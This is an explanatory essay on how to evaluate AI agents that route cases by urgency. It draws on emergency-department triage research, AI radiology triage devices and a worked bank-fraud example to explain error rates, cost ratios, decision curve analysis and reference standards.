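# How to Evaluate AI Agents That Decide Which Cases Are Urgent

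## What a routing decision is and how it can go wrong

A routing agent is an AI system that assigns each incoming case to a route or a place in a queue and has the authority to act on the assignment. The cases may be patients, bank customers, flagged posts or support tickets. Some agents only separate urgent cases from non-urgent ones. Others choose among several queues or pass a case to a person.

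Software that does at least part of this job is already common in hospitals. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 87 devices for sorting medical scans. Most detect one dangerous condition and move suspicious scans up the radiologist's list. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the British bank NatWest that questions customers in a chat and sends them to the team for fraud, scams or disputed payments. The agent is built on a large language model, a system trained on text that can hold a conversation.

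### A place in a queue

A routing decision determines which cases are handled first and which team handles them. Whether it is right depends on the other cases waiting, whereas a chatbot's answer can be judged on its own. A fraud investigator or a doctor does the work afterwards, so a bad routing decision does harm by delaying that work. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* measures this delay for patients with a bleed around the brain, a torn aorta or a major heart attack. It compares the time from arrival to the key orders for tests and treatment between patients whose urgency nurses had rated too low and those rated correctly.

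How much a position is worth depends on who else is waiting. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, worked this out for a radiologist whose scans arrive at random. In their busy clinic, scans come in at 80% of the rate at which the radiologist can read them, each takes ten minutes on average, and one in ten shows the disease. If the radiologist reads them in order of arrival, a scan waits 40 minutes on average. Now add a device that flags 95% of the diseased scans and, wrongly, 12% of the healthy ones, and let flagged scans interrupt everything else. Flagged scans then wait about 2 minutes, and the rest about 50 (counting interruptions). The average wait for a diseased scan becomes

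0.95 × 1.9 + 0.05 × 49.7 ≈ 4.3 minutes,

so the device saves roughly 36 minutes per diseased patient. In a quiet clinic, with scans arriving at 30% of capacity, the same device saves only a few minutes. There is hardly a queue to jump.

The device adds no reading capacity, so it can shorten some patients' waits only by lengthening others'. About a fifth of the scans now wait 2 minutes and four fifths wait 50, so the average is still about 40. A diseased patient whom the device misses waits 50 minutes, ten more than if the clinic had never bought it, because the scans it flagged, rightly or wrongly, are read first.

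Flagging more cases stops helping at some point. In the model of Thompson and colleagues, a device saves no time if it flags every case or none, because either way the queue stays in order of arrival.

Mastrianni and colleagues extended the model to several diseases and several devices at once. In one simulation, one device detected blocked brain arteries and another detected subdural bleeds (between the brain and its outer covering). No device detected subarachnoid bleeds (closer to the brain's surface), although the simulation treated these as more urgent than subdural bleeds. Compared with using no devices, patients with the two targeted conditions waited less, but patients with subarachnoid bleeds waited much longer. Testing each device only on its own disease would have shown two successes and missed this delay.

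False alarms add to this cost. In a simpler simulation with a single device for blocked arteries, patients with subdural bleeds waited up to about 15 minutes extra at the setting that saved the most time for the target patients. As the device flagged more and more healthy scans, that delay grew to about 50 minutes. (These are simulations that agree with queueing theory. Nobody has yet checked the several-device version against hospital records.)

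### Triage and the Emergency Severity Index

Emergency departments met this problem long before software did, and their name for the solution is triage. ACEP and ENA's *Emergency Department Triage* (2025), a policy that the American College of Emergency Physicians issued together with the Emergency Nurses Association, defines triage as a rapid evaluation that establishes "the order and/or location in which the patient should be seen". Nurses do most of it. In the United States they nearly always use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale that two emergency physicians conceived in 1998. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of US emergency departments use it. The nurse works through four questions in order:

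- **A.** Does the patient need an immediate lifesaving intervention? If so, the patient is level 1, the most urgent.
- **B.** Is the situation high-risk, or is the patient newly confused, or in severe pain or distress? If so, level 2.
- **C.** How many kinds of resources (laboratory tests, imaging, intravenous fluids and so on) will the patient need? Two or more means level 3, one means level 4, none means level 5.
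- **D.** Are the vital signs out of range? For an adult that means a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute, or blood oxygen below 92%. If so, the nurse reconsiders and may raise the level.

One of the handbook's examples is a 28-year-old woman with abdominal pain whose last period was eight weeks ago. She would otherwise be a level 3, but her heart rate is 120 and her blood pressure is 92/50. The nurse moves her to level 2 because she may be bleeding internally from a ruptured ectopic pregnancy.

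The levels are ranks, and the handbook warns against averaging them. Levels 1 and 2 are based on danger, while levels 3 to 5 are based mostly on how much work the patient will need. According to ACEP Now's *Data Driven Approach Yields New Approach for Emergency Department Triage*, 50 to 70% of patients get level 3, where waits are long and the clinical course is uncertain.

An ESI level also does not set a waiting time, although other scales do. In the Manchester Triage System, a level 2 patient should get care within 10 minutes and a level 3 patient within 60 (van Veen and Moll, 2009, *Reliability and validity of triage systems in paediatric emergency care*). An ESI level does not fully determine the order of care either. Many departments send levels 4 and 5 to a separate fast track, and *Does Practice Match Protocol?* examines how often those patients see a provider before sicker patients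 who arrived within ten minutes of them.

The handbook says the level must describe the patient's risk, not the state of the department. Colleagues sometimes press a nurse to lower a level because the beds are full, and the handbook calls this dangerous. The same rule suits agents, because how urgent a case is and where it goes given today's queue are separate questions. If an agent labels fewer cases urgent whenever the queue is long, it has merged the two questions, and nobody can compare its labels from a busy day with those from a quiet one.

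Researchers have studied how triage nurses rate urgency because many nurses apply the same written scale, quickly and with little information, and hospitals record both the level assigned and what happened next. Researchers can also give many nurses the same written case. In *Nurses’ accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, Jordi, Grossmann and colleagues (2015) had nurses in four Swiss hospitals rate 30 standard cases, and measured their accuracy, their agreement with one another and their confidence. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) instead used records of 5.3 million visits, and estimated that about a third were assigned the wrong level.

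*Pediatric emergency triage systems* (Simon, Schvartsman and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes reliability from validity. Reliability is whether another rater, or the same rater at another time, gives the same level. Validity is whether that level matches the real urgency, which it may not do even if every nurse agrees on it.

### Counting the errors

Undertriage means giving a case a less urgent route than it needed, and overtriage means giving it a more urgent one. Both terms come from medicine but apply equally well to routing decisions at a bank.

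To measure triage errors, van Veen and Moll treat triage as a diagnostic test for urgency. They split the five levels into two groups, for instance with levels 1 and 2 as urgent and the rest as not urgent. This loses information, because a level 1 patient whom the nurse rates 2 no longer counts as an error, and a level 2 patient rated 5 counts the same as one rated 3. Van Veen and Moll accept the loss because confusing the top two levels matters less clinically than rating a level 2 patient as level 3 or less urgent.

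Suppose a bank receives 10,000 messages, and 100 of them report fraud in progress, where money is leaving an account and quick action might stop it. Only those 100 are urgent, and we assume for now that everyone knows which they are. Agent A marks 600 messages urgent, including 80 of the 100 fraud reports.

| Agent A | Fraud in progress | Other messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked urgent | 80 | 520 | 600 |
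| Marked not urgent | 20 | 9,380 | 9,400 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Agent B marks 1,500 urgent and catches 95.

| Agent B | Fraud in progress | Other messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked urgent | 95 | 1,405 | 1,500 |
| Marked not urgent | 5 | 8,495 | 8,500 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

A has undertriaged 20 messages and overtriaged 520. B has undertriaged 5 and overtriaged 1,405. The usual measures are all ratios of cells in these tables:

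- Sensitivity is the share of truly urgent cases that the agent routed as urgent (for A, 80 of 100).
- Specificity is the share of non-urgent cases that it routed as not urgent (9,380 of 9,900).
- Positive predictive value is the share of cases marked urgent that really were urgent (80 of 600).
- Negative predictive value is the share of cases marked not urgent that really were not (9,380 of 9,400).
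- Accuracy is the share of all cases that it routed correctly (9,460 of 10,000).

A third "agent", which marks nothing urgent, is worth setting beside the other two.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Nothing urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 95% | 0% |
| Specificity | 94.7% | 85.8% | 100% |
| Positive predictive value | 13.3% | 6.3% | undefined |
| Negative predictive value | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
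| Accuracy | 94.6% | 85.9% | 99.0% |

Ranking the three agents by accuracy exactly reverses their ranking by frauds caught. This happens because only one message in a hundred is urgent, so accuracy equals 0.01 × sensitivity + 0.99 × specificity, and sensitivity barely affects it. Negative predictive value is little better as a guide, since even the agent that misses every fraud scores 99.0%.

Real evaluations do report overall accuracy. Atreya and colleagues tested their bank agent on about 3,000 simulated customers and found that it classified cases more accurately than the old phone menu, with a gain of up to 30.6% for the best model. They don't separately report how many fraud cases went to the wrong team. Their agent sorts cases by type, not urgency, and its mix of cases may be far less lopsided than one in a hundred, so it may well do better on the cases that matter most, but the overall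 accuracy figure can't show whether it does.

An "undertriage rate" also needs a stated denominator. Agent A's 20 missed frauds are 20% of all frauds, 0.2% of all messages, and 0.21% of the low-priority stream (the cases the agent routed as not urgent). All three figures are correct, so a vendor can choose which one to report. Predictive values have a different weakness because they change with the mix of cases. If one message in ten reported fraud, Agent A would have a positive predictive value of about 63% instead of 13.3%, even with the same sensitivity and specificity.

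Whether B is better than A depends partly on how much worse a missed fraud is than a false alarm, and partly on how many messages the fraud team can open before the money is gone. Suppose the team can open 600 and takes the urgent ones in order of arrival. With Agent A, it opens everything marked urgent and reaches 80 frauds. With Agent B, it opens 600 of the 1,500 messages marked urgent and reaches about 38. If the team can open 1,500, it reaches 95 frauds with B and about 82 with A (the 80, plus a couple in the low-priority stream). Van Veen and Moll, and Simon and colleagues, warn of the same problem in hospitals, where high sensitivity with low specificity can leave the truly urgent patients waiting longer.

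### How far the comparison with nurses holds

The nurse and the agent both sort cases quickly on incomplete information and pass them to somebody else, and we can tabulate their errors in the same way. So the methods for studying one should mostly work for the other.

The nurse has more information than an agent that reads messages. The Emergency Nurses Association tells nurses that a patient's appearance, effort of breathing, pulse and skin may be all they need to spot someone in immediate danger. The agent has the customer's words and perhaps some account data. It can ask questions, as the NatWest agent does, but a customer who hasn't realized that a payment was fraudulent may not give a useful answer.

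The nurse can also raise a patient's urgency level if the patient worsens in the waiting room before a doctor or other provider has seen them. A message waiting in a queue doesn't show such changes, so the agent's first decision stands unless its builders make it reassess the case when new information comes in.

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 50 clerks sort the bank's messages and one of them mistakes a certain wording for a routine complaint. About one in fifty messages with that wording is misrouted, and a colleague may notice. If the bank instead runs one model everywhere and the model makes that mistake, nearly every message with that wording goes to the low-priority stream, on every shift, and a second copy used as a check will tend to repeat the error. Agent A's table would look the same whether its 20 misses were unrelated errors or messages from 20 victims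 of the same scam.

This argument is based on how companies deploy such systems rather than on measured results, and it can be taken too far. Nurses' errors are not independent either. The handbook cites studies that found undertriage of older patients, and less urgent ESI levels for Black patients than for white patients in the Veterans Administration system, so nurses across the profession can make the same mistakes. A language model may also route the same message differently on different runs. Still, I expect copies of one model to share more errors than nurses do, and by enough to matter for testing. A researcher can find more kinds of error by recruiting more nurses, but running more copies of one model adds very little, so the variety has to come from the test cases.

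## Put a price on each kind of error

Agent B catches 15 more frauds than Agent A but raises 885 more false alarms. Whether that is a good trade depends on the cost ratio, which is how many times worse one undertriaged case is than one overtriaged case. At a cost ratio of 50, the bank would accept up to 50 needless urgent checks to avoid one missed fraud.

Evaluators who don't choose a ratio still use one implicitly. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that ranking agents by accuracy is the same as ranking them by total cost at a ratio of 1. They used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences. At two of the three conferences, more than half the papers reported accuracy.

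Another common habit is to pick the cut-off that maximizes sensitivity plus specificity. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) points out that this amounts to setting the cut-off at the prevalence, the share of cases that are truly urgent. At the bank the prevalence is 1%, which corresponds to a cost ratio of 99, with a missed fraud counted as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Agent B wins on sensitivity plus specificity (1.81 against 1.75), but nobody at the bank chose that cost ratio.

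### The routing threshold

Suppose an agent estimates the risk that a message reports fraud in progress, and call that risk p. If the agent marks the message urgent, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, at a cost of C_over. If it marks the message not urgent, it makes a mistake with probability p, at a cost of C_under. Marking the message urgent is the cheaper choice when

p × C_under > (1 − p) × C_over,

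which rearranges to

p > C_over / (C_over + C_under).

At a cost ratio of 50 the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. So the agent should mark a message urgent even when it is 97% sure that nothing is wrong. (This only works if a stated risk of 2% really means 2%, which is a matter of calibration and needs its own test.)

Now take one overtriaged message as the unit of cost and apply the ratio of 50 to the bank's two agents:

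- Agent A costs 520 + 50 × 20 = 1,520 units.
- Agent B costs 1,405 + 50 × 5 = 1,655 units.

A is cheaper. B catches 15 more frauds but raises 885 more false alarms, or 59 for each extra fraud, so B becomes cheaper only if a missed fraud costs more than 59 times as much as a false alarm. If that ratio is below 6.5, the bank would do better to mark nothing urgent, and if it is above 1,699, the bank would do better to mark everything urgent. The bank therefore doesn't need an exact ratio. If everyone agrees that it is between 10 and 50, A is the better agent.

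### Finding the ratio

Where the harm is mostly money, the bank can estimate the ratio from its own records. Suppose the average fraud in progress takes £680, and urgent handling saves 30% of that, or £204, compared with the ordinary queue. Moving a message to the front costs an extra £4 of staff time, whether or not it turns out to be fraud. If p is the probability of fraud, marking the message urgent pays when p × £204 is more than £4, so the threshold is 4/204, again about 2%. A missed fraud costs the bank a net £200 (£204 lost minus £4 of staff time saved), 50 times the cost of a false alarm.

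Only the part of the £680 that urgent handling can save affects the threshold, so an urgent route that achieves little should have a high threshold even when the event is terrible. If urgent handling saved 15% instead of 30%, the ratio would drop to 24.5 and the threshold would rise to 3.9%. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) makes the same point about a drug that prevents heart attacks but causes a side effect, as bad as a heart attack, in 1% of patients. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, it is worth giving to patients whose risk is above 10%. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%.

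Many harms have no such ledger, so someone has to ask people how bad each error is. Few people can say how many times worse one error is than another, but they can often answer a question about their own work. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) suggests asking a urologist how many men he would send for a biopsy to find one aggressive prostate cancer. If he says at most ten, he accepts nine needless biopsies to find one cancer, so his cost ratio is 9 and his threshold is 10%. A fraud investigator could say how many messages she would interrupt other work to open to find one fraud in progress. If she says at most 51, her cost ratio is 50.

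The evaluator should write down how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm before anybody runs a test. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* (2023) describes developers who choose a threshold after seeing the results. Their model for deciding on cancer biopsies performs well at thresholds between 25% and 50%, so they recommend those thresholds. But doctors usually biopsy at a risk of around 10%, and at that threshold patients would do better if the doctors ignored the model and biopsied everyone. In the same way, a vendor selling Agent B could look at the test results and then claim that a missed fraud is 60 times as bad as a false alarm because that ratio favors Agent B.

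### Comparing agents when people disagree about the price

Experts often disagree widely about how much worse one error is than another. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumor is malignant, to help surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. When researchers asked clinicians from several countries how high the risk should be before choosing advanced surgery, the thresholds they considered reasonable ranged from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold implies that conservative surgery on a malignant tumor is 19 times as bad as advanced surgery on a benign one, while 40% implies it is only 1.5 times as bad.

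Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and a colleague introduced in 2006, deals with this by comparing the options at every ratio in the agreed range. For each ratio it uses a quantity called net benefit:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives ÷ cost ratio) ÷ number of cases.

Here a true positive is an urgent case marked urgent, and a false positive is a non-urgent case marked urgent (overtriage). The calculation uses the cost ratio to convert false alarms into an equivalent number of frauds, then subtracts that number from the frauds caught. Agent A catches 80 frauds and raises 520 false alarms per 10,000 messages. At a cost ratio of 50, those false alarms offset 520 / 50 = 10.4 frauds, which leaves 80 − 10.4 = 69.6. Agent A is as useful as an agent that catches 69.6 frauds and raises no false alarms.

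The method also works for agents that give only a label, without a risk. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* handles a yes-or-no test by treating its answers as risks of 100% and 0%. Marking nothing urgent scores zero at every ratio. For the bank, the net benefit per 10,000 messages is as follows:

| Cost ratio | Threshold | Agent A | Agent B | Everything urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 28.0 | −45.5 | −890.0 |
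| 20 | 4.8% | 54.0 | 24.8 | −395.0 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 69.6 | 66.9 | −98.0 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 74.8 | 81.0 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 0.5% | 77.4 | 88.0 | 50.5 |

At any one ratio, net benefit ranks the agents exactly as total cost does. Its advantage is that people who disagree about the ratio can use the same table. If the fraud team says 20 and the complaints team says 50, they would still choose the same agent. If the complaints team says 100, the teams would choose different agents, and somebody has to settle the disagreement.

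The comparison should include the two crude policies because an agent can do worse than they do. In an invented example from Vickers and colleagues, 100 men have a suspicious blood test and 25 of them have aggressive cancer. A new marker would spare 25 men a needless biopsy but miss 3 cancers, giving it a sensitivity of 88%. At a ratio of 9, biopsying all 100 men has a net benefit of 16.7%, against 16.4% for the marker. At a ratio of 19, the figures are 21.1% and 19.4%, so a hospital with either ratio should not use the marker.

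When the best choice changes within the agreed range, Flores and colleagues propose averaging the cost over the range. For ratios from 20 to 200, the average favors Agent A clearly if every threshold counts equally, but only narrowly if every doubling of the ratio counts equally. The average is useful for choosing among dozens of candidate models. For a choice between two agents, it is better to show people at the bank the table, because the average mostly hides the disagreement in a choice of weighting that few of them would understand.

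### What undertriage costs

Hospitals have to estimate the harm from sending a patient to the wrong place, since the patient might have died anyway, whereas a bank can look up its losses. Much of the evidence comes from severely injured people, because ambulance crews must decide whether to take them to a trauma center (a hospital with staff and equipment ready for such injuries) or an ordinary hospital.

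Researchers in Ontario examined the records of 11,398 severely injured patients who reached an emergency department alive. About 66% went straight to a trauma center, 30% went to an ordinary hospital first and were then transferred to a trauma center, and 4% died at the first hospital before they could be transferred. The odds of dying within 30 days were 24% higher (95% confidence interval 10% to 40%) for undertriaged patients, meaning those who went to an ordinary hospital first. This difference appeared only when the researchers included the 4% who died before transfer, who made up 22% of all deaths. Among patients who reached a trauma center, the death rate was the same whether they arrived directly or by transfer.

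*Undertriage of Pediatric Major Trauma at a Spanish Pediatric Trauma Center* (Abril-Molina, Díaz-Rueda and Ocete-Hita, 2026) has the same gap. It found no link between undertriage and how well children functioned afterwards, but its data cover only children who reached the center's intensive care unit. Children who died on the way, or whom the first hospital never transferred, are missing, so the result is weak evidence of the full harm of undertriage.

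Two other studies found more deaths after undertriage. *Right patient to the right place* matched undertriaged patients with correctly triaged ones of similar background and injury severity, and found that 20% of the undertriaged patients died in hospital, compared with 13% of the others. *Effect of under triage on early mortality after major pediatric trauma* used the records of 1,143 injured children in the French Alps. Among those who needed specialized care, undertriage raised the risk of death within 24 hours by 6.0 percentage points according to one statistical method and 3.1 according to another. Both figures are rough because only 19 children in the whole study died that early. Patients weren't randomly assigned to hospitals in any of these studies, and matching can't remove every difference between the groups. Still, all the studies that include early deaths found more deaths after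 undertriage.

The harm can also fall mostly on one kind of patient. *The Norwegian national trauma registry* reports that in 2023, 254 of 1,060 severely injured patients in Norway arrived at hospitals that had not called out the trauma team for them. Of these 254, 38 died, all but two of them over 64 and all but one after a low-energy fall, such as a slip at home. Some would have died even with the best care. But if an agent's misses cluster in a group like this, an average price for a miss may be too low for that group.

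For most routing agents, undertriage means a longer wait, and the evidence on waiting is less direct. Another team in Ontario studied 13.9 million emergency visits by patients whom doctors saw and sent home between 2003 and 2008. They compared shifts where similar patients averaged less than an hour in the department with shifts where they averaged six hours or more. Among patients whom nurses had placed in the two least urgent levels, the share who died within a week was 0.020% on the fast shifts and 0.045% on the slow ones. Among more urgent patients, it was 0.094% and 0.151%. After the team adjusted for age, complaint and other differences, the odds of death were 1.7 to 1.8 times as high on the slow shifts in both groups.

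These figures describe crowded shifts, not individual patients' waits. The researchers doubted that delay alone explained the deaths, since doctors on a crowded shift may also skip tests or send people home too early. Still, it is striking that the relative increase was about as large for low-priority patients as for urgent ones.

*The association between length of stay in the emergency department*, a Swedish analysis of 639,385 adults, also found the strongest link between long stays and death in the lowest priority group, where patients with the longest stays had 49% higher odds of dying within 30 days. In the top priority group, longer stays were associated with lower odds of death, presumably because the sickest patients leave the emergency department fastest, for intensive care or surgery.

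Short delays may do little damage. *Emergency Department Boarding and Mortality* pooled studies of patients who waited in the emergency department for a hospital bed after doctors had decided to admit them. Waits longer than six hours were significantly linked to death in hospital, but waits of up to six hours were not. In fraud, by contrast, most of the money is probably gone within the first minutes. In both fields, the harm from an undertriaged case depends on how long low-priority cases wait. A bank that opens low-priority messages within ten minutes should use a lower ratio than one that opens them the next morning.

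None of this research produces a cost ratio. It measures what happens to patients who wait or go to the wrong place, but nobody has measured the harm from overtriaging one patient on the same scale.

### Overtriage delays urgent cases too

Overtriage is much the more common error in emergency departments. In the records that Sax and colleagues studied, nurses overtriaged 28.9% of visits and undertriaged 3.3%, almost nine to one. It would be a mistake to read this as a cost ratio of nine. The ratio concerns the next step, meaning how many more false alarms a department would accept for one fewer miss, and totals don't reveal that. (Agent A's totals are 26 to one, yet A is the right choice at a ratio of 50.)

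Besides costing staff time, false alarms hold up real emergencies, as they did in the radiology simulations. Suppose one investigator handles the bank's urgent messages, each takes ten minutes on average, and she could clear 2,000 of them in the time it takes 10,000 messages of all kinds to arrive. If messages arrive at random and the work times vary in the usual way for such models, the average wait in the urgent queue is

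10 minutes × load ÷ (1 − load),

where the load is the number of urgent messages divided by 2,000. With Agent A the load is 0.3 and an urgent message waits about 4 minutes. With Agent B the load is 0.75 and the wait is 30 minutes.

So B finds 15 more frauds, but the 80 that A finds wait seven times as long, assuming B catches them too. On average, each extra message in the queue adds more than two minutes to the combined wait of those real frauds. The delay grows quickly as the queue fills up. If the investigator could clear only 1,600 messages, the wait would be 6 minutes with A and two and a half hours with B.

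This limits the threshold formula, which assumes that each false alarm does the same harm however many there are. Flores and colleagues distinguish independent decisions from those that share a fixed quota, such as intensive care beds. Net benefit at a chosen ratio suits independent decisions. With a fixed quota, it makes sense to rank the cases by risk and work down the list until capacity runs out, and the evaluator should count how many urgent cases are reached before then.

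A team with a fixed capacity can still use the cost ratio to check whether it is big enough. If the bank sets the ratio at 50, it should treat every message with a risk above 2% as urgent. If the team runs out of time while messages at 5% are still waiting, the bank either needs more investigators or has set the ratio too high.

### The targets in trauma care

Trauma systems rarely state how much worse one kind of error is than the other, and instead set a limit on each. The best-known limits come from the American College of Surgeons, whose trauma committee has treated undertriage below 5% and overtriage of up to about 35% as acceptable. Researchers usually cite the 2014 edition of the College's manual, *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient*, for these numbers. According to the College's page for the manual, a new edition came out in October 2026 and takes effect in October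 2027. Until then, the 2022 edition, last revised in July 2025, applies. Anyone borrowing the targets should check the wording of the edition in force.

The targets rest on expert judgment. For the 2022 edition, the American College of Surgeons had teams of specialists revise the standards, drawing on more than 2,000 comments from hospitals and medical associations. That is a reasonable way to write a standard for hospitals, but it doesn't show that the harms balance at 5%, and there is no reason to expect the same figure to suit a bank.

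Many real systems miss the targets by a wide margin. Undertriage was 24% in Norway, and *Direct transport vs secondary transfer to level I trauma centers* reported 60% overtriage among road-traffic victims in the Paris region. Whether a system meets the targets can also depend on how undertriage is defined. In *A regional trauma system to optimize the pre-hospital triage of trauma patients*, undertriage in one group of patients was 17.6% when it included every severely injured patient admitted to a smaller trauma center, but 8.5% when it included only those who later had to move to a larger center or who died at the smaller one.

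In the same French network, lower undertriage came with higher overtriage. Undertriage was 17.6% among patients whom crews had graded for severity and 37.2% among the rest, while overtriage was 76.6% and 57.3%, respectively. If grading caused the whole difference, it added roughly one overtriaged patient for each undertriaged patient it avoided, which is a good trade under almost any weighting of the two errors. But the two groups may have differed in other ways.

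Van Calster and colleagues object in principle to fixed limits such as "at least 90% sensitivity", because the threshold needed to meet them depends on how common urgent cases are. In the bank example, requiring 95% sensitivity means choosing Agent B, with 59 false alarms per extra fraud caught. If fraud were ten times rarer and both agents kept the same sensitivity and specificity, the same rule would mean nearly 600 false alarms per extra fraud caught. A regulator may want a fixed limit because it is easy to audit, but the trade-off it implies between false alarms and missed cases changes whenever the mix of cases does.

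### Who should set the ratio

In the medical examples, doctors set the range of thresholds. Vickers and colleagues give the reasoning of a urologist whose own threshold for a biopsy is about a 10% risk of cancer. He can imagine colleagues going as low as 6 or 7%, but he thinks nobody should go below 5%, because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection and the risk of cancer ought to be higher than that. He also can't imagine many patients refusing a biopsy at a risk above 20%, so the study should cover 5% to 20%. Setting the range this way takes a few minutes, and others can challenge every step.

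Vickers and colleagues don't think patients need to help set the range for a study, because the range already allows for patients' different preferences and each patient still decides about his own biopsy. That reasoning doesn't apply well to routing agents, because the agent uses one threshold for everybody and customers can't decide whether their own messages go to the back of the queue.

The people who run the agent also tend to bear the cost of only one of the two errors. A manager sees the false alarms in this month's staffing bill, while a customer bears much of the loss from a missed fraud. A manager who sets the ratio alone will probably set it too low. The bank should at least consult the investigators, the people who deal with victims, and some customers. A named person who is responsible for the outcome should sign the result. The vendor and the evaluator should have no part in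 setting the ratio, because the vendor wants to sell the agent and the evaluator has to judge it.

Any threshold for marking a case urgent implies how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, though some people will object to putting a price on a missed heart attack or suicide threat. A man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer, but not at 19%, is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as a needless biopsy, even if he would never put it that way. A bank that buys Agent A instead of B has decided that one more caught fraud isn't worth 59 false alarms. An organization that refuses to accept any miss has to mark every case urgent, which is the same as having no triage. Vickers and colleagues similarly point out that people who say they don't know the right threshold can't use the model to decide anything without one.

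The objection is stronger against some ways of setting the price than others. A cost ratio compares two harms, so nobody has to put a sum of money on a life. But if the bank prices frauds by the pounds lost, a theft of £200 from someone who needs it for rent counts a tenth as much as a theft of £2,000 from someone who will barely notice, and an agent tuned to those prices will treat the poorer customer's case as less urgent. The bank can avoid this by giving every fraud the same price or by pricing the harm to the customer instead of the amount stolen.

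A few rules can also be absolute. The Emergency Severity Index assigns level 1 to any patient who needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, without weighing other factors, and a bank could likewise give top priority to any message that mentions suicide. Such a rule treats a missed case as infinitely worse than a false alarm within one narrow category. This is practical only if few other messages fall into that category, so the evaluator should count them.

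## Decide what counts as the correct route

In the tables for Agents A and B, we assumed we knew which 100 messages reported fraud in progress. In practice, the evaluator has to find out by using a reference standard, which is a rule or panel used to decide the correct route for each case. Experts can judge where a case should have gone from what was known when it arrived, or the evaluator can look up what happened to it afterwards.

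What counts as the correct route can greatly change the result of an evaluation. Moon, Shim and colleagues (2019), in *Triage accuracy and causes of mistriage*, asked three experienced emergency nurses to read the initial nursing notes of 1,267 patients in South Korea and decide the correct urgency level. Hinson, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index*, compared the nurse's level at a hospital in Brazil with one the treating doctor entered at the end of each visit, knowing how it had turned out. In California, Sax and colleagues worked out the correct level from the treatment each patient later received.

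| Study | Source of the correct level | Undertriage, share of visits | Overtriage, share of visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon and colleagues | Experts reading the first notes | 10.3% | 4.3% |
| Hinson and colleagues | Treating doctor, after the visit | about 9% | about 8% |
| Sax and colleagues | Treatment recorded later | 3.3% | 28.9% |

Undertriage was more than twice as common as overtriage in Korea, while in California overtriage was far more common. The hospitals, training and triage scales differed, so the standard can't explain the whole reversal, but it probably explains a good part of it. The Californian rule counts many patients as overtriaged because they turned out to need few tests, which nobody could have known from the first notes.

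### What experts get wrong

An expert who sees only what the nurse saw can judge the decision fairly. Moon and colleagues first checked on nine written cases that their three experts agreed with one another. They also dropped 63 records in which triage had taken half an hour or more, because a doctor or senior nurse might have corrected the triage level in that time.

But the experts never saw the patients. If a nurse didn't notice that a man was sweating, the notes don't mention it, and the expert will approve a level that was too low. The experts also seem to have seen the nurse's own level, which makes it easier to agree with the nurse.

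Experts may also end up checking whether someone followed the scale's rules. The most common error in the Korean study, 64 of 186, was misapplying the rules about pain. One nurse gave level 2 to a woman with stable vital signs who rated her abdominal pain at 6 out of 10, when the rules called for level 3. That mistake doesn't show much about whether she was in danger. If the scale underrates a dangerous condition, experts who apply it faithfully will underrate that condition too.

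Moon and colleagues note that a second nurse can't easily reassess a live patient, because that delays treatment. Evaluators of routing agents don't have this problem, since a fraud investigator, for example, can at any time read exactly the message that the agent read, without delaying the case.

### What outcomes get wrong

Evaluators can easily collect outcomes for millions of cases without relying on a panel's opinion of each one, but no outcome is the same as urgency. *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index* (Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 studies and found no generally accepted reference standard for urgency, so it used admission to intensive care and death soon after triage instead. The index's pooled sensitivity was about 82% for each outcome, but individual studies ranged from 46% to 100% for death.

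Death is a rough substitute for urgency. It misses urgent patients whom fast treatment saves, and it includes patients at the end of a long illness who may die soon whatever the nurse decides. Mirhaghi (2025), in *Comment on van wegen et al*, discusses a comparison in which 12.4% of patients in the least urgent category died in hospital under a Dutch triage system, 6.3% under the Manchester system and 0.8% under the ESI. The researchers who made the comparison took this as a sign that the ESI undertriages less. But some of the gap may come from how the scales define their lowest level. The ESI reserves level 5 for patients who need no tests or other resources, and dying patients rarely fit that description.

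Hindsight is a problem even with a better outcome measure. Suppose a woman arrives with a sudden, severe headache. The nurse suspects a bleed in the brain and moves her up the queue, but a scan finds nothing and she goes home with a painkiller tablet. Under Sax and colleagues' rule, she counts as overtriaged because she needed only one resource, the scan. But the nurse was right to move her up, and would be right to do the same for the next patient like her.

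The Brazilian doctors had the same problem in a different form, because they already knew how each visit had ended when they chose its level. Hinson and colleagues checked these levels by showing that "undertriaged" patients were admitted to hospital more often than others with the same initial rating. This is weak support, because knowing who was admitted could have influenced the doctors' choices.

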